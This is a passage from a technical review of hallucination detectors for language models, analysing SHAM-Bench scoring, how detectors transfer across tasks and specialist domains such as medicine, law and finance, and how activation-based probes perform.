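Huang and Lane conclude that trained detectors often do well on familiar data and worse elsewhere, while prompted models that reason are more robust. The two detectors trained on RAGTruth have by far the best scores on data-to-text and on questions with passages, two tasks whose examples all come from RAGTruth. GPT-5-mini leads on open questions, biographies and translation, and its scores vary least between tasks.

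### Full marks for flagging nothing

Those averages depend heavily on how the benchmark scores clean responses. For a single response, F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN count the words that a detector rightly flags, wrongly flags and misses. If the response is clean and the detector flags nothing, the formula gives 0/0, so the score has to be set by a separate rule.

Huang and Lane don't state, even in their appendix on the metric, what score an empty prediction gets on a clean response, but one of their results implies that it is above zero. On clean responses alone, the small open model Qwen3-4B averaged 0.13 without reasoning and 0.67 with it. TP is always zero on a clean response, so the average can rise above zero only if an empty prediction earns credit. If it earns full credit, as is usual, Qwen3-4B flagged nothing in 13% of the clean responses without reasoning and in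 67% with it.

A detector that never flags anything would then score the same as the share of clean responses. *RAGTruth* does not list that share for its test set, but its results limit it, because the hallucinated share can't exceed p/r for a detector with precision p and recall r. A prompted GPT-3.5 had a precision of 18.8% and a recall of 84.4% on the questions, so at most 22% of the answers were hallucinated. The same calculation gives at most 64% for data-to-text and 26% for summaries.

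The table compares the resulting minimum scores with the scores of real detectors on the RAGTruth parts of SHAM-Bench. Its last two columns give F1 from earlier tests on the same RAGTruth test set. Those tests counted overlapping characters instead of averaging a score for each response, so a detector that flags nothing gets zero.

| RAGTruth task | Flag nothing | RAGTruth-trained | LettuceDetect | FAVA | GPT-5-mini | RAGTruth-trained, by characters | LettuceDetect, by characters |
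|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | about 0.78 or more | 0.865 | 0.833 | 0.695 | 0.603 | 0.582 | 0.644 |
| Data-to-text | about 0.36 or more | 0.654 | 0.614 | 0.243 | 0.528 | 0.535 | 0.600 |
| Summaries | about 0.74 or more | 0.835 | 0.695 | 0.761 | 0.541 | 0.388 | 0.446 |

On the questions, a detector that flags nothing would beat FAVA and GPT-5-mini and come close to LettuceDetect. Over the whole benchmark, it would score at least 0.23, compared with PsiloQA's 0.239, even if it scored zero on open questions, biographies, translation and FaithBench.

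OLMo-3-7B-Think, another small open model, ran with a prompt that a program had optimised for F1 on a handful of examples. On data-to-text, it apparently flagged almost nothing. Its precision, recall and F1 were all 0.36, by word and by sentence, exactly what a system that flagged nothing would score. On the RAGTruth questions it scored 0.790, far above GPT-5-mini.

The scoring rule also changes which detector looks better. In SHAM-Bench, the RAGTruth-trained model beats LettuceDetect on all three RAGTruth tasks, but LettuceDetect scored higher on all three when Kovács and Recski counted characters. The comparison isn't exact, because they wrote their own scoring code after finding that the RAGTruth team had not published any for this test. Still, small differences in code are unlikely to explain a reversal on every task.

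A detector's score can drop steeply between datasets without any change in its skill. The RAGTruth-trained model scores 0.835 on RAGTruth summaries and 0.357 on the benchmark's largest set, XSum summaries that Zhou and colleagues adapted from Maynez and colleagues' data. About three quarters of the RAGTruth summaries are clean, compared with 9% of the XSum ones. The precision and recall in the RAGTruth paper imply that the model leaves about 90% of clean summaries unflagged. If it did so on both sets and averaged 0.30 on hallucinated summaries in both, it would score about 0.75 on RAGTruth and 0.35 on XSum, a drop of 40 points. The measured drop is 48 points, so most of it could come from the different share of clean summaries.

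### Comparisons on unfamiliar data

Comparing detectors on the same dataset avoids much of this problem, especially where few responses are clean. On the six datasets that don't come from RAGTruth, GPT-5-mini averages 0.46, compared with 0.37 for the RAGTruth-trained model, 0.36 for LettuceDetect, 0.35 for PsiloQA and 0.32 for FAVA. GPT-5-mini beats the RAGTruth-trained model on five of the six, by 4 to 21 points. Its lead on unfamiliar tasks therefore seems real, though much smaller than the trained models' drops suggest.

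GPT-5-mini's lead may have little to do with prompting. With reasoning, the prompted Qwen3-4B averages 0.37 on the same six sets and OLMo-3-7B-Think averages 0.38, about the same as the RAGTruth-trained model. GPT-5-mini is probably more capable than any of the other models, including a Llama 2 from 2023. Nobody has trained GPT-5-mini on RAGTruth to see whether it would lose its advantage elsewhere.

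PsiloQA's detector flags far too much because 96% of the English examples in its training data contain a hallucination. On biographies, it marked 99% of the hallucinated words, but only 24% of the words it marked were hallucinated, about the same as the overall rate of 23%, so it must have flagged nearly everything. Its best sentence-level score, 0.906 on the XSum summaries, is also no better than flagging everything, because 91% of those summaries contain an error and most are a single sentence. Its score of 0.556 on Mu-SHROOM, a set of short answers to open questions, shows some skill, since flagging every word there would give at most 0.49.

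A higher threshold or a correction for the hallucination rate might remove many of the PsiloQA detector's false alarms. More training examples without hallucinations might also help. Such examples make up about a fifth of PsiloQA across all 14 languages (*When Models Lie, We Learn*), so a detector trained on the full dataset may well flag less than the one trained on English.

No detector did well on FAVABench. The RAGTruth-trained model had the best score, 0.327, GPT-5-mini reached 0.260, and FAVA scored 0.235, even though its own developers made the benchmark. Huang and Lane call FAVA's score unexpectedly poor, but it is mostly a sign that the set is difficult, at least with the evidence that the detectors received. The responses are the longest in SHAM-Bench, at 278 words on average. FAVA also learned from inserted errors rather than natural ones.

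AlignScore, which was trained on 15 datasets to judge whether one text supports another, did badly on structured records. Its sentence-level F1 on data-to-text was 0.290, compared with 0.492 for MiniCheck, 0.635 for GPT-5-mini and 0.752 for the RAGTruth-trained model. Only a quarter of the sentences it flagged contained an error. Huang and Lane think its training data probably included no such records, and that MiniCheck did better because it started from a larger language model.

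Unfamiliar records can't be the whole explanation, because AlignScore and MiniCheck also did poorly on questions with ordinary passages (0.492 and 0.466, compared with 0.842 for LettuceDetect). They may do poorly because they check a sentence against the source without using the question, and an answer such as "Yes, usually within two days" can't be checked on its own. A detector that treats every sentence as a factual claim may also mark chatty openings, such as "Based on the provided passages, here are the steps", as unsupported.

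### What reasoning adds

Reasoning before answering raised the overall score of a prompted GPT-5-mini from 0.425 to 0.498, with the largest gain on data-to-text, from 0.321 to 0.528. Qwen3-4B rose from 0.298 to 0.442, and OLMo-3-7B from 0.383 to 0.425, although OLMo's two scores come from separately trained versions of the model.

Huang and Lane write that reasoning helped every model on every task, but their word-level results contain three exceptions. Qwen3-4B got slightly worse on biographies (0.362 to 0.328) and translation (0.347 to 0.338), and OLMo got much worse on questions with passages (0.670 to 0.539). The scoring of clean responses probably explains OLMo's drop. Without reasoning, OLMo rarely flagged anything, which scores well on a set where about four in five answers are clean. With reasoning, it found more real errors, and its average on hallucinated responses rose from 0.28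 to 0.39.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, tested reasoning with an ordinary F1 for whole responses, which gives no credit for leaving clean responses alone. GPT-4o improved on all three RAGTruth tasks:

| Detector | Questions | Summaries | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 47.6 | 68.2 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 62.3 | 74.6 | 86.6 |
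| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 58.6 | 67.4 | 86.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 59.9 | 70.0 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on RAGTruth | 75.3 | 69.9 | 91.5 |

GPT-4o gained most on questions because it raised fewer false alarms. Its precision rose from 33% to 51%, while its recall fell from 88% to 80%. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained less than 3 points on every task, so the size of the benefit depends a lot on the model. The last row confirms that training on RAGTruth helps on RAGTruth's questions and data-to-text, even with a metric that doesn't reward empty predictions. But on summaries, GPT-4o with reasoning was 5 points better than the trained model.

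### Old outputs, late evidence and doubtful labels

RAGTruth supplies 41% of SHAM-Bench's examples and about 37% of the weight in the overall score, because that score averages across tasks. Two detectors were trained on RAGTruth, so their high overall scores are not good evidence of broad skill, as Huang and Lane acknowledge. The problem also partly works against their conclusion, since GPT-5-mini came second overall even though RAGTruth gave its main rival an advantage.

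Another 38% of the examples come from Zhou and colleagues' 2021 dataset, whose summaries and translations predate modern chatbots. The dataset supplies 55% of the summarisation examples and all of the translation examples. A detector's translation score therefore measures how well it finds errors in the output of systems such as mBART, which few people now use. LettuceDetect scores higher than GPT-5-mini on the old XSum summaries (0.559 against 0.514) but lower on FaithBench (0.307 against 0.387), where the summaries come from more recent language models.

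For biographies and open questions, Huang and Lane used GPT-5 to retrieve a source for each response after human annotators had labelled it. If the retrieved text leaves out a true fact, a detector that relies only on that text will flag the fact and be marked wrong, while one that uses facts learned in training may accept it and be marked right. This could favour GPT-5-mini, which has probably learned more facts than the smaller models. These sets make up only 9% of the examples but a third of the overall score, and two of GPT-5-mini's three largest leads over the RAGTruth-trained model are on them.

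Errors in the labels could matter as much. In the unchecked verdicts reported earlier, GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of the spans that GPT-5-mini missed completely to labelling mistakes. If those verdicts are right, the mistakes account for about 1,600 spans, or 16% of all labelled spans in the benchmark. Excluding them, GPT-5-mini would have found at least part of 89% of the remaining spans instead of 75%.

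This probably overstates GPT-5-mini's performance. Two models from the same company may make the same mistakes, and GPT-5.4 checked only the spans that GPT-5-mini had missed. Removing only those spans would improve GPT-5-mini's score more than any other detector's, and would leave in place any wrong labels that matched its predictions. Huang and Lane expect the ranking of detectors to stay the same despite wrong labels, but they didn't relabel a sample to check.

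Even careful annotators disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov scored each annotator of the 154 English Mu-SHROOM responses against the majority of the other annotators, and the average character-level F1 was 0.653. GPT-5-mini's word-level score on Mu-SHROOM in SHAM-Bench is 0.642. The figures use different units and possibly different reference labels, but they suggest that GPT-5-mini is already about as close to the labels as a typical annotator. A detector would struggle to score much higher on Mu-SHROOM without learning the annotators' habits.

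### Other tests of transfer between tasks

In one experiment, *When Models Lie, We Learn* trained mmBERT, a multilingual relative of ModernBERT, on RAGTruth's questions, on English PsiloQA, or on both, and tested each version on the same data. The table gives average precision in per cent, which measures how well the detector ranks hallucinated characters above clean ones across all thresholds.

| Test set | Trained on RAGTruth questions | Trained on PsiloQA | Trained on both |
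|---|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM, short answers | 46.5 | 70.2 | 67.3 |
| HalluEntity, biographies | 40.9 | 56.3 | 63.4 |
| FAVABench, longer answers | 18.6 | 23.1 | 17.4 |

PsiloQA was the better training set for all three. It had an advantage on Mu-SHROOM because it contains errors elicited from the same language models that wrote Mu-SHROOM's answers. It also has roughly four times as many English examples as RAGTruth has questions. On the biographies, which are the clearest case of a change of task, training on the combined data beat training on RAGTruth alone by 22 points.

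That gain didn't improve the detector's decisions about which text to flag. The overlap between flagged and labelled text (their intersection divided by their union) was 28% after training on RAGTruth and 26% after training on both. So the detector trained on both ranked errors in biographies much better but used a poor threshold for separating them from clean text. A new threshold could partly fix this.

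The same paper directly estimates LettuceDetect's target drop. On PsiloQA's English test set, the smaller version of LettuceDetect had an average precision of 54.2%. The same kind of network, trained with the same settings on PsiloQA, reached 81.6%. Some of that 27-point gap may come from the PsiloQA-trained network learning GPT-4o's labelling patterns, which the training and test data share.

Yang and colleagues report a case in which further training only on question answering seemed to improve a detector on another task. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, already trained on RAGTruth labels, and had one copy write hallucinated answers to questions while another learned to detect them. After three rounds, the detector's F1 rose from 72.2 to 81.4 on data-to-text, but only from 69.7 to 71.1 on question answering and from 68.5 to 70.5 on summarization.

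Surprisingly, data-to-text improved most even though the new data had no examples of it, probably because the detector began to flag more responses. Its recall on the task rose from 61% to 77%, while its precision fell from 88% to 86%. About 64% of the data-to-text responses are hallucinated, so flagging every response would give an F1 of 78. The detector started below that score and finished 3 points above it. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained directly on RAGTruth to mark errors without explaining them scored 91.5, so training on questions was less effective than training on good examples of the task itself.

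Results are more encouraging on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets that includes news summaries, meeting summaries, long answers and claims from Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on reasoning that Qwen2.5 had produced for RAGTruth examples. Its average macro-F1 on the collection, excluding the part that comes from RAGTruth, was 81.4, compared with 86.2 for a prompted GPT-5.2. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for hallucinated and for clean text, so a detector that flags everything or nothing scores poorly. A small model trained on a single dataset can evidently do quite well on other tasks as long as the sources are ordinary prose.

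The largest gap between Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 was on a task that Qwen3-4B had been trained on. RAGTruth includes summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles, yet on AggreFact's CNN/Daily Mail summaries, which older systems wrote, Qwen3-4B scored 66.8 and GPT-5.2 scored 87.9. On summaries of meetings, which RAGTruth doesn't contain, Qwen3-4B scored 83.8 and GPT-5.2 scored 79.8.

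## Moving a detector to unfamiliar subject matter

A detector trained on news summaries may have to check summaries of medical consultations, court opinions or company accounts. The task stays the same, but the text is full of terms, figures and conventions that were rare in the detector's training data. Few tests change only the subject, because specialist datasets usually have their own generators, document formats and annotators. Lin and colleagues trained a detector on one conference's peer reviews, and it did well on another's, but both conferences cover machine learning, so the result doesn't show how the detector would do on an unfamiliar subject.

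Suppose that a patient tells a doctor:

> I get pain after every meal. I'm still taking the Glucophage.

A language model turns this into a clinical note:

> Postprandial pain. Continues metformin.

The note is correct, because "postprandial" means "after a meal" and Glucophage is a brand name for metformin. But the two texts share only the word "pain", so a layperson might well mark the rest of the note as unsupported. "Preprandial pain", meaning pain before a meal, would be an error, but neither the layperson nor a detector that mostly compares wording could tell it from the correct version.

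*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026) uses both of these substitutions as examples of correct notes that a literal check rejects. In its test, a prompted judge checked notes on 100 consultations. When the prompt required explicit support in the transcript, the judge flagged 35.2% of claims on average, compared with 10.4% for human annotators. The judge flagged 9.1% when a second prompt accepted medical synonyms and reasonable inferences and it could also consult medical reference data. That is close to the annotators' rate, but the judge and the annotators may have flagged different claims.

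*Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* compared six language model judges with radiologists. Agreement on hallucinations was low, between 0.37 and 0.55. A fuller description of the rating scale raised agreement for three models and lowered it for the other three.

Part of the drop in Augnito's experiment came from a looser labelling rule rather than better medical knowledge. The second prompt allows "likely peptic ulcer disease" for a patient who has burning stomach pain and takes antacids. The annotation prompt in *AgenticSum* (2026) forbids relying on clinical knowledge or plausible inference, so the same diagnosis would count as a hallucination there. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) falls in between. Its annotators could accept general medical advice, but every fact about the patient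 had to come from the source.

Numbers cause other difficulties. If a company's accounts list revenue of $250 million and cost of sales of $100 million, they support a gross margin of 60%, even though that figure doesn't appear in them. To confirm it, a detector has to find both numbers in a table, know the formula and calculate (250 − 100)/250.

### News, legal bills and biomedical articles in 2024

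Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, kept the task and the generators the same and varied the subject matter. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL each summarised 50 news articles, 50 US legislative bills and 50 biomedical articles. Two experts in each field (linguists for news, attorneys for bills and doctors for biomedicine) marked the sentences that the source did not support.

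The table gives the share of unsupported sentences, calculated from the average counts per summary. Below that, it gives the rank correlations between four detectors' scores and the experts' labels, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| | News | Legal bills | Biomedical articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences | 13% | 11% | 4% |
| QAFactEval | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| QuestEval | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
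| SummaC-ZS | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Proportion of copied three-word sequences | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Agreement between the two experts (kappa) | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The specialist summaries contained fewer errors than the news summaries. Ramprasad and colleagues suggest that the generators had learned more about the news in training and so added more from memory. The generators also copied more from the biomedical articles, which leaves less room for invention. News summaries had more added material, while errors in the two specialist fields more often misrepresented the source.

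All four detectors' scores matched the experts' judgments much less closely outside news. None beat the simple measure of copying in any field, so even their respectable news scores may depend a lot on word overlap.

The biomedical correlations are weak evidence of poor transfer, though. Only 4% of the sentences in the 100 biomedical summaries were unsupported, or about 16 sentences, and the two doctors seldom agreed on which summaries had errors. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) gives two general reasons for unreliable medical labels: doctors have little time for each text, and they sometimes disagree about the case itself.

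Unreliable labels limit how well even a perfect detector can correlate with them. If we treat kappa as a rough measure of one expert's reliability and average two experts' labels, the maximum correlation is about 0.85 for news, 0.73 for bills and 0.51 for biomedicine. The best detector reached 70% of that maximum on news, 41% on bills and 22% on biomedicine, so disagreement between experts probably explains only part of the decline. Nobody trained a detector on bills or biomedical articles for comparison, so the rest could reflect either poor transfer or errors that are harder to detect.

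The study is now mainly of historical interest, because both generators are several generations old and the detectors date from 2021 and 2022.

### Summaries of longer documents

In later tests, detectors did not consistently score lower on specialist text than on news. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) tested newer detectors on summaries of several kinds of document. The table gives their AUROC. The small version of MiniCheck appears twice because it was tested in two ways, once scoring each summary as a whole and once averaging its scores for individual sentences.

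| Source | Average words in source | AlignScore | MiniCheck (small), whole summary | MiniCheck (small), by sentence | MiniCheck (7B) | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum news articles | 361 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| CNN/Daily Mail articles | 519 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Groups of news articles | 669 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Government reports | 2,008 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
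| Legal opinions | 2,874 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 4,407 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Chemistry papers | 4,612 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Detectors got some of their better results and most of their worst ones on news. Every detector performed close to chance on summaries that combine several news articles, while AlignScore and GPT-4o got their best scores on government reports. The form of the source evidently matters at least as much as its subject.

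Scientific papers seem difficult partly because their summaries are long. The small MiniCheck's score on the arXiv papers rose from 0.62 to 0.79 when it checked the summaries one sentence at a time. Splitting the source at natural breaks in its structure, instead of into fixed-size chunks, raised the score to 0.85. The same change raised its score on legal opinions from 0.61 to 0.69.

Every detector scored lower on the chemistry papers than on the arXiv papers. The papers and summaries are about as long in both datasets, so length doesn't explain the difference. The prompted GPT-4o lost 6 points and AlignScore lost 16. GPT-4o's drop suggests that chemistry errors are harder to find or less consistently labelled, and AlignScore's larger drop may partly reflect a failure to transfer. The generators and annotators also differ between datasets, and no one trained a detector on chemistry for comparison.

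The legal results are even less certain because legal experts labelled only 50 summaries, too few to rank the detectors reliably. Other legal evidence is scarce. For *HalluDetect* (2025), language experts reviewed a detector's output on legal chats. The paper compares the detector with two general ones, HHEM and LettuceDetect. Those two were built to check single responses, so applying them to long conversations changed the task as well as the subject matter.

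### Detectors trained in the target field

In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) report one of the steepest drops in performance. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on HaluEval, a dataset that includes deliberately wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.977 on held-out HaluEval examples but 0.515 on SciFact, which pairs biomedical claims with research abstracts that support or contradict them. On SciFact, its accuracy of 34.9% and F1 of 0.517 are exactly what it would get by flagging all 106 test claims if 37 were contradicted.

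They then trained three other versions on 484 SciFact examples:

| Detector | Training data | AUROC on SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | HaluEval | 0.515 |
| DeBERTa | SciFact | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa | HaluEval, then SciFact | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT | SciFact | 0.808 |

PubMedBERT was pretrained on biomedical papers, and its score shows that a small model can do the task reasonably well. With so few test claims, each AUROC is uncertain by about ±0.1, but PubMedBERT's lead is larger than that.

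DeBERTa gained only 0.07 from training on SciFact instead of HaluEval, so its target drop was much smaller than its source drop of 0.46. SciFact's 484 training examples were probably too few for DeBERTa, which had learned almost nothing from 2,100 HaluEval examples. The small target drop therefore doesn't show that HaluEval was nearly as good a training set.

Chundru and Biswas blame the drop on technical vocabulary, cautious wording and unfamiliar reasoning, but the task and the origin of the errors also changed. People wrote the SciFact claims, so any stylistic cues the detector had learned from HaluEval's wrong answers were useless there. When Chundru and Biswas removed the source, the detector's F1 on HaluEval question answering fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, so it probably relied on such cues, or on implausible answers, for at least part of HaluEval.

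For a larger test in medicine, Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues (2025), in *MedHal*, converted medical exam questions, clinical notes and research summaries into hundreds of thousands of true and false statements. They fine-tuned several models on these statements and tested them on three smaller sets that people had annotated or edited:

- notes on conversations between patients and clinicians, from *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025), in which clinical experts labelled natural errors
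- summaries of patient records by language models, in which medical students labelled natural errors
- clinical notes in which medical students had inserted errors

The table gives macro-F1 before and after the medical training. HallOumi and FaithLens are general hallucination detectors, while Llama and Qwen are general language models.

| Model | Conversations | Patient records | Inserted errors |
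|---|---|---|---|
| HallOumi-8B | 0.44 → 0.64 | 0.46 → 0.69 | 0.83 → 0.98 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.50 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.95 → 0.98 |
| FaithLens (no medical training) | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.91 |

Medical training improved HallOumi by 15 to 23 points. This isn't strong evidence that detectors need training in their target field, because Qwen3-8B did almost as well as the improved HallOumi without medical training and hardly benefited from adding it. On MedHal's own test set, the original HallOumi had an F1 of only 0.07 for hallucinated statements, so it must have missed nearly all of them. The medical training may mostly have corrected this tendency and taught HallOumi a new format. Training it on an equally large set of non-medical statements would show how much the subject mattered, but Lamarche and colleagues didn't try this.

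FaithLens had the best score on conversations and one of the worst on patient records. Both sets are medical, but the detector judges a single statement in the first and a whole summary in the second. A difference in format can evidently lower a detector's score by 29 points within one field.

General training in a specialist field doesn't seem to be enough for detection either. Two medical versions of Llama-3-8B did no better than the original on conversations, though one did better on the other two sets. *MedHallu* (2025) reports that general language models beat medically fine-tuned ones at finding medical hallucinations. In finance, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that specialised models were little better than their base models at finding inserted errors, perhaps because they were trained for other tasks, such as predicting share prices. PubMedBERT's success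 on SciFact came from combining biomedical pre-training with examples of the detection task.

Detectors work better on financial text when their method suits its errors. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) splits answers about company filings into separate claims and checks each type of claim differently. For a calculated figure, it picks one of 47 formulas, looks up the inputs and recalculates the result, allowing a difference of 0.5% for rounding. Its detector, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, reached an F1 of 91.4%, compared with 76.3% for HHEM. Adjusting HHEM with 500 financial examples and giving it better retrieved evidence added roughly 5 points, which left about two thirds of the gap.

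Some of FinGround's advantage may come from the labels. Three financial experts annotated the test answers, but elsewhere the paper treats GPT-4o's labels as the reference, which would favour a detector trained by GPT-4o. The detector still scored 90.8% on 200 examples that experts labelled without seeing GPT-4o's labels. Its remaining weaknesses are typical of the field. Hedges such as "approximately" caused about half of its false alarms, and it caught only 71% of wrong figures that were within 5% of the true value.

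Errors in financial terms can be as hard to detect as errors in financial figures. In *K-FinHallu* (2026), a Korean benchmark with inserted errors, subtle changes to financial jargon were hard for models of every size to detect. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on explained examples still matched or beat the leading general models overall.

### Do different subjects use different neurons?

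*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, a study from April 2026, looks for a possible cause of poor transfer inside the generator. Earlier research had identified a small set of neurons whose activity predicts whether a language model will answer a general-knowledge question wrongly. Snehit and Pujith Vaddi tested whether the same neurons predict errors on other subjects. They selected the neurons separately for each subject:

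1. Ask a language model questions on the subject, and label each wrong answer a hallucination.
2. For each neuron, multiply its activation *a* by the length of its vector of outgoing weights *w*. The product, *a*‖*w*‖, estimates how much the neuron contributes to the output.
3. Train a classifier to predict wrong answers from these products, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. The neurons whose weights are not zero are the "hallucination neurons".

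This leaves very few neurons. In one model, 131 of the hundreds of thousands of candidates remained for general knowledge. The table gives AUROC averaged over five language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the average score of the classifiers trained on the other five subjects.

| Subject | What the language model had to do | Trained on this subject | Trained on another subject |
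|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | answer trivia questions | 0.861 | 0.536 |
| Law | choose a court's holding from five options | 0.796 | 0.597 |
| Finance | label a sentence's sentiment, with three options | 0.811 | 0.568 |
| Science | answer school questions with four options | 0.802 | 0.590 |
| Morality | make a two-way moral judgement | 0.846 | 0.574 |
| Code | decide whether code is vulnerable | 0.585 | 0.515 |
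| Average | | 0.783 | 0.563 |

The average gap of 0.22 is a target drop, so harder test questions can't explain it. But every change of subject also changed the task, and a "hallucination" in the finance set only means that the model misjudged a text's sentiment.

Classifiers transferred unusually well between law and science. Those trained on law scored 0.698 on science, and those trained on science scored 0.722 on law. In Mistral-7B, the scores were 0.873 and 0.845. The Vaddis suggest that this is because both subjects involve structured reasoning, but these are also the only two sets with conventional multiple-choice questions, so the classifiers may have learned something about choosing between lettered options. The subject labels are also debatable, since *HalluScan* (2026) uses the same "science" questions as its example of common sense.

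Of the 150 transfers, 42 scored below 0.5, which is worse than chance, although many were close to 0.5 and some test sets were tiny (the smallest had 26 answers). In Nemotron-4B, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on morality, so it usually ranked correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. In Phi-3.5, a classifier trained on law scored 0.256 on morality.

The Vaddis offer three explanations for the poor transfer, which their data can't separate:

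- **Stored knowledge:** facts about different subjects may be stored in different neurons, and the classifier detects failures to retrieve them.
- **Reasoning:** different subjects may require different kinds of reasoning, each with its own circuits.
- **Confidence:** a model may be overconfident on one subject and underconfident on another, so the same signal means different things.

They favour the first two, partly because of the scores below chance and the transfer between law and science. Answer format could explain both results just as well. If a model answers "yes" too often about code and "no" too often about morality, neurons that are active when it answers "yes" would predict errors on code and correct answers on morality. Asking about every subject in the same format would test this.

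The selected neurons also vary for reasons unrelated to the subject. When the Vaddis retrained a classifier on the same data with a different random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons selected by either version were selected by both. Two subjects can therefore have different lists of neurons even if the underlying signal is partly the same. The neurons don't seem to cause the errors either, because switching them off changed the hallucination rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

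## Detectors that read a model's internal activations

The classifiers that picked out "hallucination neurons" are one kind of probe. They transferred badly between subjects, but other probes have worked well on text from language models that were absent from their training data. The results differ partly because of how researchers tested the probes, and partly because probes take a language model's activations as input rather than words.

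CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained their simplest probe in three steps:

1. Run the source and the response through a language model. It doesn't have to be the model that wrote the response, because researchers can feed the response in token by token as if the model were producing it.
2. Choose one of the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, and record the activations there for each token. This gives a list of numbers, h, usually several thousand long.
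3. Using tokens that people have labelled, fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for hallucinated tokens and close to 0 for the rest. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

Training on the library summary would raise the score of "wing" and lower the score of "Monday". It would change only w and b, not the language model.

To score a whole response, the developer must either use the activations at one token or average them over several. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the choice can matter a lot. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the most useful activations are those at "Hartford". With Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes at the answer had an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 at the last token. With Llama 3 8B, the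 gain on trivia was only 0.02.

How well a probe transfers also depends on which layer it reads, and a high in-domain score doesn't show which layer to use. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly. On negated versions of the same statements, their AUROC was close to zero, meaning they nearly always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes on middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

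Probes have a transfer problem that text-based detectors lack, because each probe reads the activations of one particular model. Weights fitted to one model's activations don't apply to another's, and the two models' activation vectors may differ in length. Loading the same model at a different numerical precision can also worsen a probe's performance. This happened by accident during the development of *Grounding Probes* and lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

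Activations also encode the prompt's task and format, and other information that helps the model predict the next word. A probe with thousands of weights can use any of this information if it happens to correlate with the labels. CH-Wang and colleagues' best probes had an F1 above 90% on two of their three tasks, but transferred poorly from one task to another and from synthetic errors to natural ones.

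### One score for three tasks

*ReDeEP* (2024) describes a detector that uses two measurements instead of raw activations. One estimates how much a model draws on the source, and the other estimates how much it draws on knowledge stored in its weights. The risk of hallucination should be higher when the model draws less on the source and more on stored knowledge. On RAGTruth responses by Llama 2 7B, the detector had an AUROC of about 0.73.

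Dubanowska and colleagues calculated its score separately for each task and compared it with their rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. They also tested SAPLMA, an earlier probe that uses a small neural network, and an ordinary linear probe. The table gives AUROC. The counts in the first row follow from the precision of a classifier that flagged every response.

| | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries | All three together |
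|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated responses | 123 of 150 | 52 of 150 | 51 of 150 | 226 of 450 |
| ReDeEP | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Task-only rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA | 0.548 | 0.570 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| Linear probe | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

Every detector scores higher on the three tasks together than on any one of them. To see why, suppose that task A has 80 hallucinated responses and 20 clean ones, while task B has 20 hallucinated and 80 clean. A detector scores every response in A above every response in B, but ranks the responses within each task at random. Across both tasks, pairing each of the 100 hallucinated responses with each of the 100 clean ones gives 10,000 pairs, and AUROC is the share of these in which the hallucinated response has the higher score.

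| Hallucinated response from | Clean response from | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| A | A | 1,600 | 800 |
| B | B | 1,600 | 800 |
| B | A | 400 | 0 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 8,000 |

The detector's AUROC is 0.80 overall but 0.50 within each task. It has learned which task usually produces bad responses, but it can't distinguish bad responses from good ones within the same task.

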